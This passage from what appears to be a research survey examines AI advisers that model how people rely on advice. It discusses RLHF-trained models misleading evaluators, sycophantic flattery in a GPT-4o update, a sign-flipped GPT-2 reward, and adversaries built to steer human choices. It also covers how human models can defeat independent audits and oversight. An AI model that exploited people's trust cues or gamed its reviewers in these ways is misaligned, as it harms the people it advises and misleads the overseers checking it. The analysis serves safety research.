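Misleading gullible people would lower the score of a system trained for team accuracy, so there is good reason to expect that it won't mislead them. But its truth-based reward still gives it a reason to look for them, because it can raise its score by finding people who follow wrong advice and protecting them. In the two-group example, the truth-based policy shows group A less confidence on the harder questions because high confidence sways that group so easily.

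Swaroop and colleagues found that overreliance is a fairly stable trait, at least within a session. In two experiments, with 159 and 316 people, how much someone overrelied in the first half predicted how much they overrelied in the second. Personality traits were only marginally correlated with overreliance, so a system could predict overreliance better from how people respond to advice than from a personality questionnaire. An exploratory analysis suggested that people who overrely would be more accurate if they had to answer before seeing the recommendation. A company that wanted these people to accept its advice could use the same information to show them the recommendation first.

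Such information may not take long to collect. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) describes a method that estimated how forgetful each simulated user in a maze was from fewer than 100 observed steps. An assistant could use such an estimate to decide whether a user needed a reminder or direct instructions. The method started with a correct model of how memory fades, which nobody has for real people, so learning a real person's weaknesses would probably take longer.

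The reply is more convincing about which weaknesses a system will learn. A truth-based reward favours learning about loneliness or a wish for approval only if these affect the accuracy of people's decisions. Training for approval gave the chatbot an incentive to find anyone who would reward harmful encouragement, for whatever reason. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for more personalization, but concedes that learning individual preferences gives a system powerful ways to manipulate people. An adviser trained for accuracy could do without much of that information.

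Many systems also do not yet learn when to intervene or how people differ. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works on systems that adapt to people and on related methods and evidence. Only nine had a learned policy for when or how to intervene, and ten modelled uncertainty about the person, such as whether they were relying too much on the AI.

If an AI adviser has learned which people rely too much on its advice, and its owner then starts rewarding it for getting advice accepted instead of for accuracy, the people it had learned to protect from wrong advice will be among the easiest to persuade.

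## Whether modelling people is close to manipulating them

In most of the cases so far, harm began when somebody chose a bad target or a careless reward. Some researchers think that modelling people is risky even when developers choose well. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged colleagues to look for ways to build advanced AI that doesn't model people. Kumar worked at DeepMind, and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit.

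They use "human models" to mean learned models of how people think, behave or judge, such as a network that predicts whether people will approve of a described outcome. A reliance model is a human model in this sense. They were writing about *artificial general intelligence*, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and some of their worries make sense only for such AI. One is that a detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, which is hardly a risk with Vodrahalli and colleagues' networks, which have about 600 weights each. But two of their arguments also apply to advisers. They argue that people find it harder to check a system that models them, and that mistakes in building such a system are more dangerous.

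### Independent audits

Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city. The developers first run it on data from invented cities, some of them outlandish. The plans look sensible and come with arguments and supporting figures. Kumar and Garrabrant ask whether the developers should now trust it with the real city.

Whether modelling people is close to manipulating them depends on what the system knows. Suppose a system drafts a transit plan for reviewers. If it knows about transit but not about what impresses reviewers, it can't aim at looking good, so a plan that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what reviewers approve of, the plan may look good partly because of that knowledge.

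In an invented example, half of the plans are good, whichever system produces them.

| | System without a model of the reviewers | System with one |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans that pass review | 90% | 90% |
| Bad plans that pass review | 20% | 70% |
| All plans that pass review | 55% | 80% |
| Passed plans that are good | 82% | 56% |

The plans would be no better, but the reviewers would see the share of approved plans rise from 55% to 80% and might conclude that the system had improved. Approval would have become much weaker evidence that a plan is good.

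An *independent audit* is a check that the system could not prepare for. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this using *mutual information*, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. The more information a system's outputs share with human judgment, the less human judgment can serve as a separate check on them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. The student's score goes up, but it becomes a worse measure of how well the student knows the subject.

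Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher, objected that no such audit can be fully independent, because a system that does what people want must have some information about what they want. He also thought losing independence mattered far less than getting the training method right.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with the help of a second network that predicts the ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. Williams and colleagues cited this study as evidence from real people. In one task, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In a second task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct.

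Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely raised correctness. Evaluators also accepted the model's wrong answers more often than before. The acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task, from 47% to 70% in another, and from 30% to 48% in programming.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the setup. The training code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the network that scored the answers never saw the passages, so the model could do little except sound right. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design. When Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the reading task with full passages, a newer model and some smaller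 changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they still accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

The original experiment is therefore mainly evidence about what happens when developers reward a model for convincing people and give it no way to find the right answer. It provides little evidence about how often ordinary training makes models misleading.

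OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a milder case. OpenAI trained a language model to write summaries, using 60,000 comparisons by paid labelers. The model learned to copy whole sentences, and the labelers preferred its output to summaries written by people, but the researchers did not. They thought the labelers were saving time by choosing whichever summary copied from the text. The model had adapted to this shortcut, so the labelers' approval was no longer a good test of its summaries. The copying did keep the summaries accurate, and the researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries to be correct.

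### Small mistakes in building the system

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that bugs may lead developers to build a system that is close to the intended design but not identical to it. They treat possible systems as points in a space, where a system is farther from the intended design the more it deviates because of bugs. Everything near the intended design should therefore be safe. But, they write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space."

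The intended system already predicts what people will overlook and how they will react, so a small error can lead it to use those predictions against them. A system without such predictions would first have to learn to make them.

If a programmer mistyped a sign and the lung-scan software started choosing displays that minimize team accuracy, accuracy in the earlier two-display example would fall from 75% to 35%. The same mistake in software trained only to read scans would make it mark clots on healthy lungs, which doctors would probably notice quickly.

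A code change in OpenAI's GPT-2 project introduced a bug of this kind. It flipped the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people would rate worst. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the text stayed fluent because the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for departing from the original model's language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

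The case supports the argument, because the model's information about people's dislikes made the output as bad as possible instead of random. But anyone who read one sample would have seen that something was wrong. An error in a display system could be harder to spot. Li and Yin's participants generally rated harmful explanations about as highly as ordinary ones, so a hospital might not find out until it compared the doctors' diagnoses with the correct ones.

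### Selection by the designers

A system can also end up good at fooling people without containing a model of them. If developers notice a flaw in a transit plan, they reject the plan and modify the system. After many rounds, they may be left with a system that produces plans whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this *outer-loop optimization*. In *in-loop optimization*, the system itself searches for outputs that its human model predicts people will approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant consider the outer loop less worrying because it exerts weaker pressure.

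Companies that test displays on users run an outer loop. In an invented example, a company tries three displays with people who disagree with an adviser about a series of two-choice questions. The adviser is right on 70% of them.

| Display | People follow right advice | People follow wrong advice | All advice followed | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence figure | 60% | 30% | 51% | 63% |
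| Figure with reasons | 70% | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Urgent wording | 75% | 65% | 72% | 63% |

If the company keeps the display that gets the most advice accepted, it will choose the urgent wording. Team accuracy will be no higher than with the plain figure, and people will follow wrong advice more than twice as often. This can happen without anyone at the company knowing why urgency works, and without a program that predicts what any user will do.

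A single test to pick the best of several displays provides very little information about people. Choosing among four displays conveys at most two bits, and choosing among a thousand conveys about ten. A network fitted to thousands of individual responses can learn much more. But the difference shrinks if a program invents new displays, tests them and builds on the winners without human approval, because this process of design and selection is then part of the system.

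In April 2025, both loops seem to have pushed ChatGPT in the same direction. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour.

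Before the launch, OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. Three days after completing the rollout, OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

The user test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. The experts provided a more independent check, and OpenAI now says it will block launches over concerns like theirs even when user tests look good.

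### What an overseer can tell apart

In a conversation with Shah published in August 2021, Garrabrant still thought that a system that models people might end up manipulating them. But his main worry was now that someone inspecting the system may be unable to tell modelling from manipulation.

He thought twenty years of work might produce tools for detecting whether a very capable system was thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of tools for detecting whether a system thinking about people was trying to manipulate them or help them legitimately. He therefore wanted any restriction to cover all reasoning about people, although he accepted that much of it is harmless. Finding a model of human psychology inside a physics system would then be a warning sign in itself.

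The same finding would reveal little about an adviser. Suppose an inspector finds that the lung-scan software predicts a certain doctor will give in to a stated confidence of 95% at the end of a long shift. That prediction would look the same whether the software used it to correct a mistaken diagnosis or to push through a wrong one.

Shah was more optimistic about oversight, although he agreed that it becomes harder as a task gets closer to manipulation. He mainly argued that how much a system models people depends more on its task than on the source of its feedback. A system that designs transistors will mostly learn about transistors even if people rate its work, whereas one that sells things has to learn about customers even if a computer calculates its reward from sales figures.

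Garrabrant persuaded Shah that the kind of feedback also matters. A system learns more about how its judges think when they evaluate its reasoning as well as its results. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might increase a physics system's information about people tenfold, but a marketing system's by only about 1%. He stressed that he had made up the tenfold figure.

This creates a dilemma, since judging a system's reasoning is also one of the main ways to catch it trying to manipulate people. Shah preferred to keep the oversight and accept that systems would learn something from it. He also doubted that systems knowing almost nothing about people could do enough useful work, though he favoured steering AI towards science and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Garrabrant himself saw only a small chance that AI without human models would be enough to "save the world", but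 thought that chance large enough to justify the research. He argued that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk, and that researchers had neglected the approach without human models.

### Checking an adviser against the truth

By Shah's criterion, optimizing for team accuracy is closer to marketing than to physics, because the score depends on what a person decides. That makes the person part of the task no matter how the developers collect feedback.

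Garrabrant's worry applies more to some advisers than to others. Li and Yin specified a target decision for every case, so an overseer could read the list. Vodrahalli and colleagues' loss formula is just as easy to inspect. But a large network trained directly on the outcomes of people's decisions might have no separate target that anyone could read.

But team accuracy has an advantage over the transit plan. Whether a patient has a clot does not depend on what the doctor thinks, and a later scan may settle the question. An auditor can compare the doctors' final diagnoses with the later results, which the display cannot change. This restores part of the independent audit. In the example with three displays, that audit would lead the company to choose the figure with reasons. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead of approval, their model also misled people far less often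 when it was wrong.

However, the correct answers used to judge accuracy have to come from outside the team. If a hospital treats the doctor's signed report as the right answer, whenever the software's advice leads the doctor to make a mistake, the records will show a correct diagnosis.

Even a sound audit of accuracy doesn't show how the adviser influenced the person. One display might outline the edge of a clot so that the doctor can see it, and another might flash red and show a countdown. If both raise team accuracy to 75%, they get the same result in the audit. The audit also can't detect false beliefs that happen to lead to correct diagnoses. A doctor who sees "80%" when the adviser's internal estimate is 60% may make the right diagnosis and then give the patient the wrong odds.

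Leaving the doctor's beliefs out of the reward does not protect them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) points out that a system can have an incentive to change something that is not part of its reward, if that thing interacts with something the reward does depend on. For example, software rewarded for team accuracy could raise its score by undermining the doctor's self-confidence wherever the doctor tends to be wrong. The doctor might then hesitate over similar cases when the software is down, and an audit of assisted diagnoses would not include those cases.

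The hospital could look for some of these effects by asking doctors how often they think the software is right and comparing their answers with its record, or by occasionally testing the doctors without the software. These checks would cover only the effects somebody thought to measure.

### Withholding knowledge of people

If overseers can't tell good uses of a human model from bad ones, developers might try to keep the system from having one. *Behaviorist genie*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, describes an AI that understands objects and technology but can model minds only in approved, limited ways. One aim is to stop it from manipulating its programmers. To enforce the limit, the developers would need a reliable way to tell whenever the AI was modelling a person or anything that people had partly affected.

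One objection is that the AI could rebuild the missing knowledge. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks how anyone could make an AI that predicts everything in the world well except the contents of your basement. Because facts are connected, the AI would probably build something that served the same purpose as a model of the basement without technically being one.

The same could happen in a hospital. Suppose the developers delete every record of how doctors responded to the lung-scan software, then ask a general-purpose AI to reduce deaths from clots. The AI recovers much of the deleted information by finding in the pharmacy's records that, among equally sick patients, 80% received blood thinners after an alert marked "95%" and 40% after one marked "60%".

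Disabling the part of a system that models people might not work for long, because a system that can teach itself new skills could relearn to model people if influencing them helped it reach its goal. Shah raised a related concern about AI built only for science. He thought such a system might be fairly safe if it was only somewhat smarter than people, because it would know little about them. But a far more capable system seeking more resources would have a reason to study people and could learn quickly.

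The objection is weaker for narrow systems. To rebuild knowledge of people, a system needs a general ability to learn, data that people have influenced, and an objective that this knowledge would serve. Vodrahalli and colleagues' finished display function has only two fixed numbers, so it could not rebuild such knowledge. Yudkowsky also notes that an exclusion made for practical reasons may not need to be perfect.

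Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted the effort was worthwhile. In a comment on Arbital, he wrote that he would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also thought that if an AI became dangerous as soon as it started thinking about people, it had a deep flaw that would probably cause trouble in another way.

Developers who optimize for team accuracy can't keep the AI from learning how people respond to its advice. They calculate team accuracy from the decisions people make after seeing the advice, so an AI that learns from this score also learns from those decisions.

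## How far a reliance model carries over to other tasks and people

An adviser that learns how people respond to its advice may learn little that applies to other tasks or people. The critics have less to worry about if reliance models describe only certain users or work only on the task they were learned from. A model can also go out of date when the people it describes change their habits.

### From American to British users

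Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their display function to data from Americans, then tried it unchanged in Britain. They recruited 50 people for each of two tasks, dating paintings and recognizing American cities, and compared the function's modified display with the original one.

| Task | Accuracy of the advice | Gain in final accuracy | Increase in changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 90% | 8.5 points | 10.1 points |
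| Cities | 87% | 1.7 points | 16.9 points |
| Both | 89% | 5.2 points | 14.3 points |

The modified display made British participants change their answers much more often. Americans also changed their answers more often with it, but their average increase over four tasks was only 3.3%. In the cities task, the extra changes did little to improve accuracy.

This is limited evidence against the reply that reliance models stay narrow. Only about 25 British users saw each display in each task, and the two countries are culturally close. The test also covered only the two tasks with the most accurate advice, where almost any display that made people follow the adviser more often would have helped. Vodrahalli and colleagues tested the display function, with its two numbers, in Britain, but they did not test whether the networks behind it could predict how a particular British person would respond.

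Dezfouli and colleagues also used different groups of people for fitting and testing in their choice task with two squares. Their adversary had about three-quarters as much effect on real people as on its simulated person. The researchers suggest the effect may have been smaller because the two groups differed. Some drop in effect would be likely even without such a difference, because an adversary trained on a simulation also learns to exploit the simulation's errors.

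### Differences between individuals

The radiologists accepted anywhere from half to nearly all of the same software's alerts, which suggests that a display can work on average in two countries and still fail with many individuals. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found a similar split in a much simpler setting. People guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, then could revise their guesses after seeing a fictional adviser's estimate. Some advisers were very confident (95% on average) and others were unsure (30%).

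In one version of the experiment, 126 people could buy feedback on whether the adviser was right, using one of the lottery tickets they earned for good guesses, and 44% did so at least once. Those who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate, but only 42% of the way towards an unsure adviser's. Those who bought it moved 67% and 68% of the way, so the adviser's confidence made almost no difference. A model of the average participant would have described neither group well. Because people chose whether to buy feedback, the experiment can't show whether the buyers were more careful by nature or became so because of what they learned from it.

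People also differ in which adviser they want. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) built three AI advisers for each of 121 people, based on a questionnaire about their values. One adviser recommended what the person's values favoured, another gave reasons that fitted those values but recommended the opposite, and the third gave both the favoured recommendation and fitting reasons. Across eight everyday dilemmas, people chose the adviser that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, and each of the others about 30%. This is weak evidence about reliance, since people chose an adviser but did not have to follow it. The same person may also have chosen differently from one dilemma to the next.

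Individual differences are not always large. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with an AI's help. Whether a decision was right depended heavily on the car and hardly at all on the person. This doesn't mean that they all used the advice in the same way, because people with different habits can reach similar accuracy.

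### Models with no information about the task

None of the 12 inputs to Vodrahalli and colleagues' networks describes the painting, photograph, comment or census record that the person is judging. The closest input is the person's expectation of how well the AI will do at the task. The objection that reliance models are tied to one task therefore applies poorly to these networks.

Vodrahalli and colleagues used the same networks for all four tasks. The design would also let researchers apply them to decisions about skin cancer or loans, if people again gave an answer and a confidence level before seeing the advice.

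It is unclear whether the networks would predict responses accurately on a new task. Vodrahalli and colleagues tested them on new people, but those people had answered the same questions as everyone else. A proper test of transfer would fit the networks to three of the tasks and predict responses in the fourth, which would take little effort because the data are public. People changed their answers much less often when judging sarcasm than when identifying cities, and the networks would have to account for such differences mainly through confidence and agreement. Vodrahalli and colleagues warn that other applications may need other models, and they did not test experts such as doctors.

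Even a reliance model that transfers perfectly can lead to bad advice if its owner reuses the old display on a new task. Suppose that in every task, when people disagree with the adviser on a two-choice question, they follow its advice 50% of the time with a plain display and 70% of the time with a confident one. If the adviser is right in 80% of the disagreements, the confident display raises team accuracy on those questions from 50% to 62%. On another task, where the adviser is right in only 40% of the disagreements, the same display lowers it from 50% to 46%. The owner has to recalculate which display is best for the new task, but doesn't have to relearn how people respond to each one.

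### Separate models for separate tasks

Other researchers fitted a new model for every task. Dezfouli and colleagues' three models are not interchangeable because each predicts a different kind of behavior. One predicts which square a person will pick after a reward, another whether the person will press a key, and the third how much money the person will invest. Li and Yin fitted a separate network to each of their four tasks. Their explanations scored features of the case, and a person's response to a score for working hours has no obvious counterpart when the case is a text about politics.

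A reliance model that doesn't depend on the task seems most feasible when the advice takes the same form in every task, as a confidence score can. With richer forms of advice, more of what the system learns is specific to the task.

This gives the reply some support, but the fact that a model works on only one task offers little protection if a replacement is cheap. Vodrahalli and colleagues collected their fitting data for all four tasks for about $600. The reply is stronger when records of people's responses are hard to replace, as with the radiologists.

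### A strategy that met the wrong learner

Before working with people, Dezfouli and colleagues tried their choice-task method on 1,000 simulated learners that used *Q-learning*, a rule that keeps a running estimate of how rewarding each option is and tends to choose the option with the higher estimate. They fitted a network to these learners' choices and trained an adversary against it. Later, they tested this adversary on people and tested the adversary tuned to people on the simulated learners. The table gives the share of choices that went to the target square, which would be about 50% without steering.

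| Adversary tuned to | Against Q-learners | Against simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.4% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Each adversary lost most of its effect against the opponent the other was tuned to. The effect of the one tuned to people fell from 26.4 points above an even split to 5.2.

The two adversaries learned different tactics. Against Q-learners, a few early rewards for the target square kept them choosing it most of the time, as long as the other square gave no rewards. The adversary could then use up the other square's rewards near the end. Against simulated people, the other adversary might start by rewarding the target several rounds in a row, then switch to occasional rewards once the habit had formed. It also exploited people who tended to alternate. When such a person tried the other square and won nothing, the adversary assigned that square a reward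 on the next round, when the person was likely to return to the target.

The 55.2% result doesn't show whether a reliance model would succeed or fail on a second human task. The swap kept the task the same and changed the learner, so it shows that a good steering strategy can depend closely on how its target learns. In a transfer between human tasks, the task changes but the learner is still human. People who move from dating paintings to judging loans keep their memory and much of their attitude to advice, and they surely resemble their earlier selves more than they resemble a Q-learning program. The opponents in both the 58.1% and 55.2% results were computer programs.

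### No best form of help

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* provides more direct evidence about human tasks, comparing several forms of help on two kinds of problem. In one experiment, 100 people chose the picture that completed a visual pattern. In another, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In both experiments, the researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them.

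On the visual puzzles, people were right 24.6% of the time alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time with help, depending on its form. Accuracy was highest when people saw the AI's probability for each possible answer, but the differences between forms of help were not statistically significant. On the logic questions, showing probabilities gave the lowest accuracy, 47.0%, compared with 48.5% for a bare recommendation, 55.5% for an expert's explanation and 72.5% for a language model's explanation.

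A system that had learned from the puzzles to show probabilities would therefore have chosen badly for the logic questions. But people may have trusted the probabilities equally in both tasks and received worse ones on the logic questions. The probabilities came from different AI models. On the puzzles, they were often spread over several answers, whereas on the logic questions the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The quality of the explanations differed too, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these causes.

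Reliance can depend on the adviser's role as well as the subject. When Park and colleagues asked people to consider the same three advisers for new tasks, preferences shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser that shared only their reasons to the one that also shared their decision. People chose no adviser 12% of the time when they would only consult it, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. A system fitted to people asking for advice might therefore mispredict when they would let it act for them.

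### When people notice the exaggeration

A reliance model can also expire on its original task, with its original users, because using it changes how they respond.

In an invented example, people disagree with an adviser on two-choice questions. Half of its recommendations have a 60% chance of being right, and the other half 80%. When the display shows these chances accurately, people follow 40% of the advice marked "60%" and 70% of the advice marked "80%", whether it is right or wrong. A company fits a reliance model to these responses and starts marking everything "80%". Advice with that label is now right only 70% of the time. Once people notice, they follow only 55% of it.

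| Display | Weaker advice followed | Stronger advice followed | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Everything marked "80%", at first | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| Everything marked "80%", after people notice | 55% | 55% | 52% |

The model still predicts 58%, but accuracy is now lower than it was with the honest display, because the display no longer helps people tell strong advice from weak, and they trust even the strong advice less.

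Sah and colleagues' experiments suggest that people do make this kind of correction if they can see the adviser's mistakes. In their first experiment, 184 people learned each stranger's true weight immediately after the first five guesses. Advisers who had been confident and wrong received an average credibility rating of 2.23, compared with 2.84 for those who had been unsure and wrong. Among advisers who had been right, the confident ones were rated higher, at 4.00 compared with 3.67 for the unsure ones.

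People's estimates showed a slightly different pattern. On five further photographs, people moved 84% of the way towards advisers who had been right and 54% of the way towards advisers who had been wrong. The advisers' earlier confidence made no significant difference. Confident advisers who had been wrong thus lost their advantage over unsure ones, but they did not clearly end up with less influence. Participants had a good reason to keep listening even to advisers who had just been wrong five times in a row, because they had been told that the advisers saw full-body pictures.

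In the second experiment, people who never got feedback on whether the adviser was right made no such correction. They moved 93% of the way towards confident advisers and 60% of the way towards unsure ones, and the advisers' accuracy had no effect on how far they moved. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants got no such feedback either.

An adviser's confidence also discouraged people from checking the advice. When feedback cost a lottery ticket, people bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five for an unsure adviser and 0.63 times for a confident one. If people treat AI advisers the same way, they will take longer to discover that an adviser exaggerates its confidence.

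These experiments used fictional advisers and a few photographs, so they can't show how quickly doctors or loan officers would adapt to software. In a hospital, where feedback is slow, an exaggerated display could keep working for a long time.

The expiry of a reliance model also protects people from some misusers more than others. A stolen copy would slowly become outdated, but the company that runs the adviser could keep refitting its own. Someone who wants to sell each customer a single product may not care whether the customer becomes wiser afterwards.

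### Regularities in advice taking

Some patterns of reliance recur across tasks and groups, so not every reliance model has to start from nothing. If every one did, it would be misleading to say that such systems learn human credulity. One recurring pattern is the *confidence heuristic*, which is treating an adviser's confidence as a sign of quality. Sah and colleagues' results suggest that people rely on it mainly when they can't easily check the adviser's record.

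People's confidence in their own answers also affects how often they adopt the AI's. When the AI disagreed with people about a visual puzzle, the least confident adopted its answer 81.8% of the time and the most confident 35.9% of the time. Takayanagi and colleagues found the same pattern with share prices, though even unsure people switched less than half the time. A model fitted to the puzzles would have been far off about how often investors switched, but would have correctly predicted which investors were more likely to switch. As with the ranking of displays, that may be enough for someone who wants to steer people.

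Agreement between sources is another cue. Mishra and colleagues' AI judged a car's price from both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw the two separate assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that agreement was no evidence that the verdict was correct. The verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

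People still treated agreement between the two assessments as evidence. When the assessments agreed, showing them raised the share of correct verdicts that people accepted from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong verdicts that they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them had almost no effect. The display made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes, but it slightly improved accuracy because the AI was right more often than not. Both assessments also came from the same underlying model, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts would have been.

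### Whether people are gullible

In 1764, the philosopher Thomas Reid described a "Principle of Credulity", a natural disposition to believe what other people say. Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and others seemed to support a similar idea. Participants read invented definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. If something distracted them during a "false" signal, they tended to remember the statement as true, as though they had accepted it first and needed effort to reject it.

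Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people are much more careful than this. They define *epistemic vigilance* as a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from other people. They reason that listeners want to learn the truth, while speakers want to produce some effect on listeners and may use a falsehood to do it. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them so often that listening would no longer be worthwhile. Since communication remains widespread, people must be reasonably good at judging whom and what to trust.

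Sperber and colleagues object that Gilbert's participants had no reason to care whether a Monishna was a star. Later experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov included statements that had implications if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and participants no longer accepted these automatically. Sperber and colleagues also ask how people who trust by default could notice a reason for suspicion unless they were already watching for one. They compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people trust each other not to collide but still watch how everyone moves.

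Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, reviews evidence from psychology and social science and similarly concludes that people check whether a message is plausible and adjust their trust to how competent and well-meaning the source seems.

Michaelian replies in *The Evolution of Testimony* that communication is reliable mainly because speakers are honest, and that listeners' vigilance contributes less. He draws on research into how people detect lies and how animals signal to each other. Sperber answers in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that speakers are honest largely because listeners would otherwise stop believing them.

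Both positions raise much the same worry about AI advisers. If people rely mainly on speakers being honest, any adviser whose reward does not depend on the truth can mislead them. If they rely on vigilance, they need a way to find out that the adviser was wrong, and Sah and colleagues' participants lost much of their protection when they could not find out.

A system can also exploit regularities in people's behaviour even if they aren't gullible. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, a blog post about a later book by Mercier, accepts that responding to small cues needn't be foolish, but points out that it creates opportunities for manipulation. For example, a shopper loses nothing by picking whichever of two identical toothpastes is easier to reach, but the shelf position may be worth a lot to the manufacturer.

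The same is true of the cues that vigilant people use to judge advice. Listening more to a confident doctor is sensible, because doctors who are often confident and wrong can lose their patients' trust. Believing two experts who agree is sensible too. But software can display 95% confidence as easily as 60%, and it can present one model's opinion as two. Credulity, as the critics use the word, includes these reasonable habits, and a system can learn when they fail.

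## What language models already know about moving people

Vodrahalli and colleagues' networks started with no information about people, so whatever they learned must have come from fitting about 8,000 recorded responses. By contrast, developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Much of that text shows people trying to change each other's minds, in sales pitches, sermons, advice columns and quarrels on internet forums, and it often includes the other side's answer. A model can better predict how a quarrel continues if it has learned when people give way, when they refuse to, and how they write when they are half convinced.

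Suppose a hospital replaces the lung-scan software's confidence figure with a language model that discusses each scan with the doctor, and trains the model with a reward for correct final diagnoses. The model turns out to be good at persuading doctors. It may have learned this through the reward, or it may already have had the ability and training only drew on it. The critics' claim that optimizing for the team makes a system learn human credulity depends on the first explanation.

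### Predicting choices in 160 experiments

Centaur, a language model adapted to predict human decisions, gives a rough idea of how much language models can predict without being adapted. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text, including what the participants saw and chose. The collection, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict the choices. They left its original weights unchanged and trained only added weights amounting to 0.15% of the total, which took about five days on one processor.

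The score is the logarithmic loss again, except that the "correct answer" is now whatever the person chose. Lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before the training | Purpose-built psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
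| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A model that gave a probability of 64% to every choice people made would have a loss of 0.44. Losses of 0.58 and 0.56 correspond to probabilities of 56% and 57%. So Llama, with no training on these experiments, did almost as well as models that psychologists had designed for them. Centaur also did well on six other kinds of experiment that were not in its training data. In a game where people had to guess the moves of either a person or a program, Centaur predicted people's responses correctly 64% of the time and the program's 35% of the time.

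Critics have questioned what these scores mean. According to *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices. For example, someone who has just pressed the same key five times may well press it again, whatever the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. A model that followed the new instructions would have predicted people's choices badly, but Centaur still beat the purpose-built models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the list of choices, Centaur beat the purpose-built models on two. Centaur predicted better with the real instructions, so it made some use of them.

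Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person from start to finish. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025), Centaur played a game in which one of two options paid off 80% of the time for 50 rounds and 20% of the time afterwards. People usually switch within several rounds of such a change, but in some runs Centaur never switched. On a task that measures how people explore unfamiliar options, Binz and colleagues reported humanlike exploration, while Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's behaviour differed substantially from people's.

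Other objections are about explanation. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks basic limits of human cognition and that successful prediction explains nothing by itself. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises similar concerns about inferring matching mechanisms from matching behaviour. In tests described in the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike people's.

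These last objections matter less here than the shortcut does, because an adviser can do without a theory of the mind. A prediction that the doctor will do the same as last time may be accurate, but it is the same for every display, so it doesn't help the adviser choose between displays. Dezfouli and colleagues' method also requires a simulated person who behaves realistically over many rounds, and Namazova and colleagues found Centaur weakest at this. Centaur therefore shows that language models can predict a lot about people's choices, but it is poor evidence that the models can change those choices.

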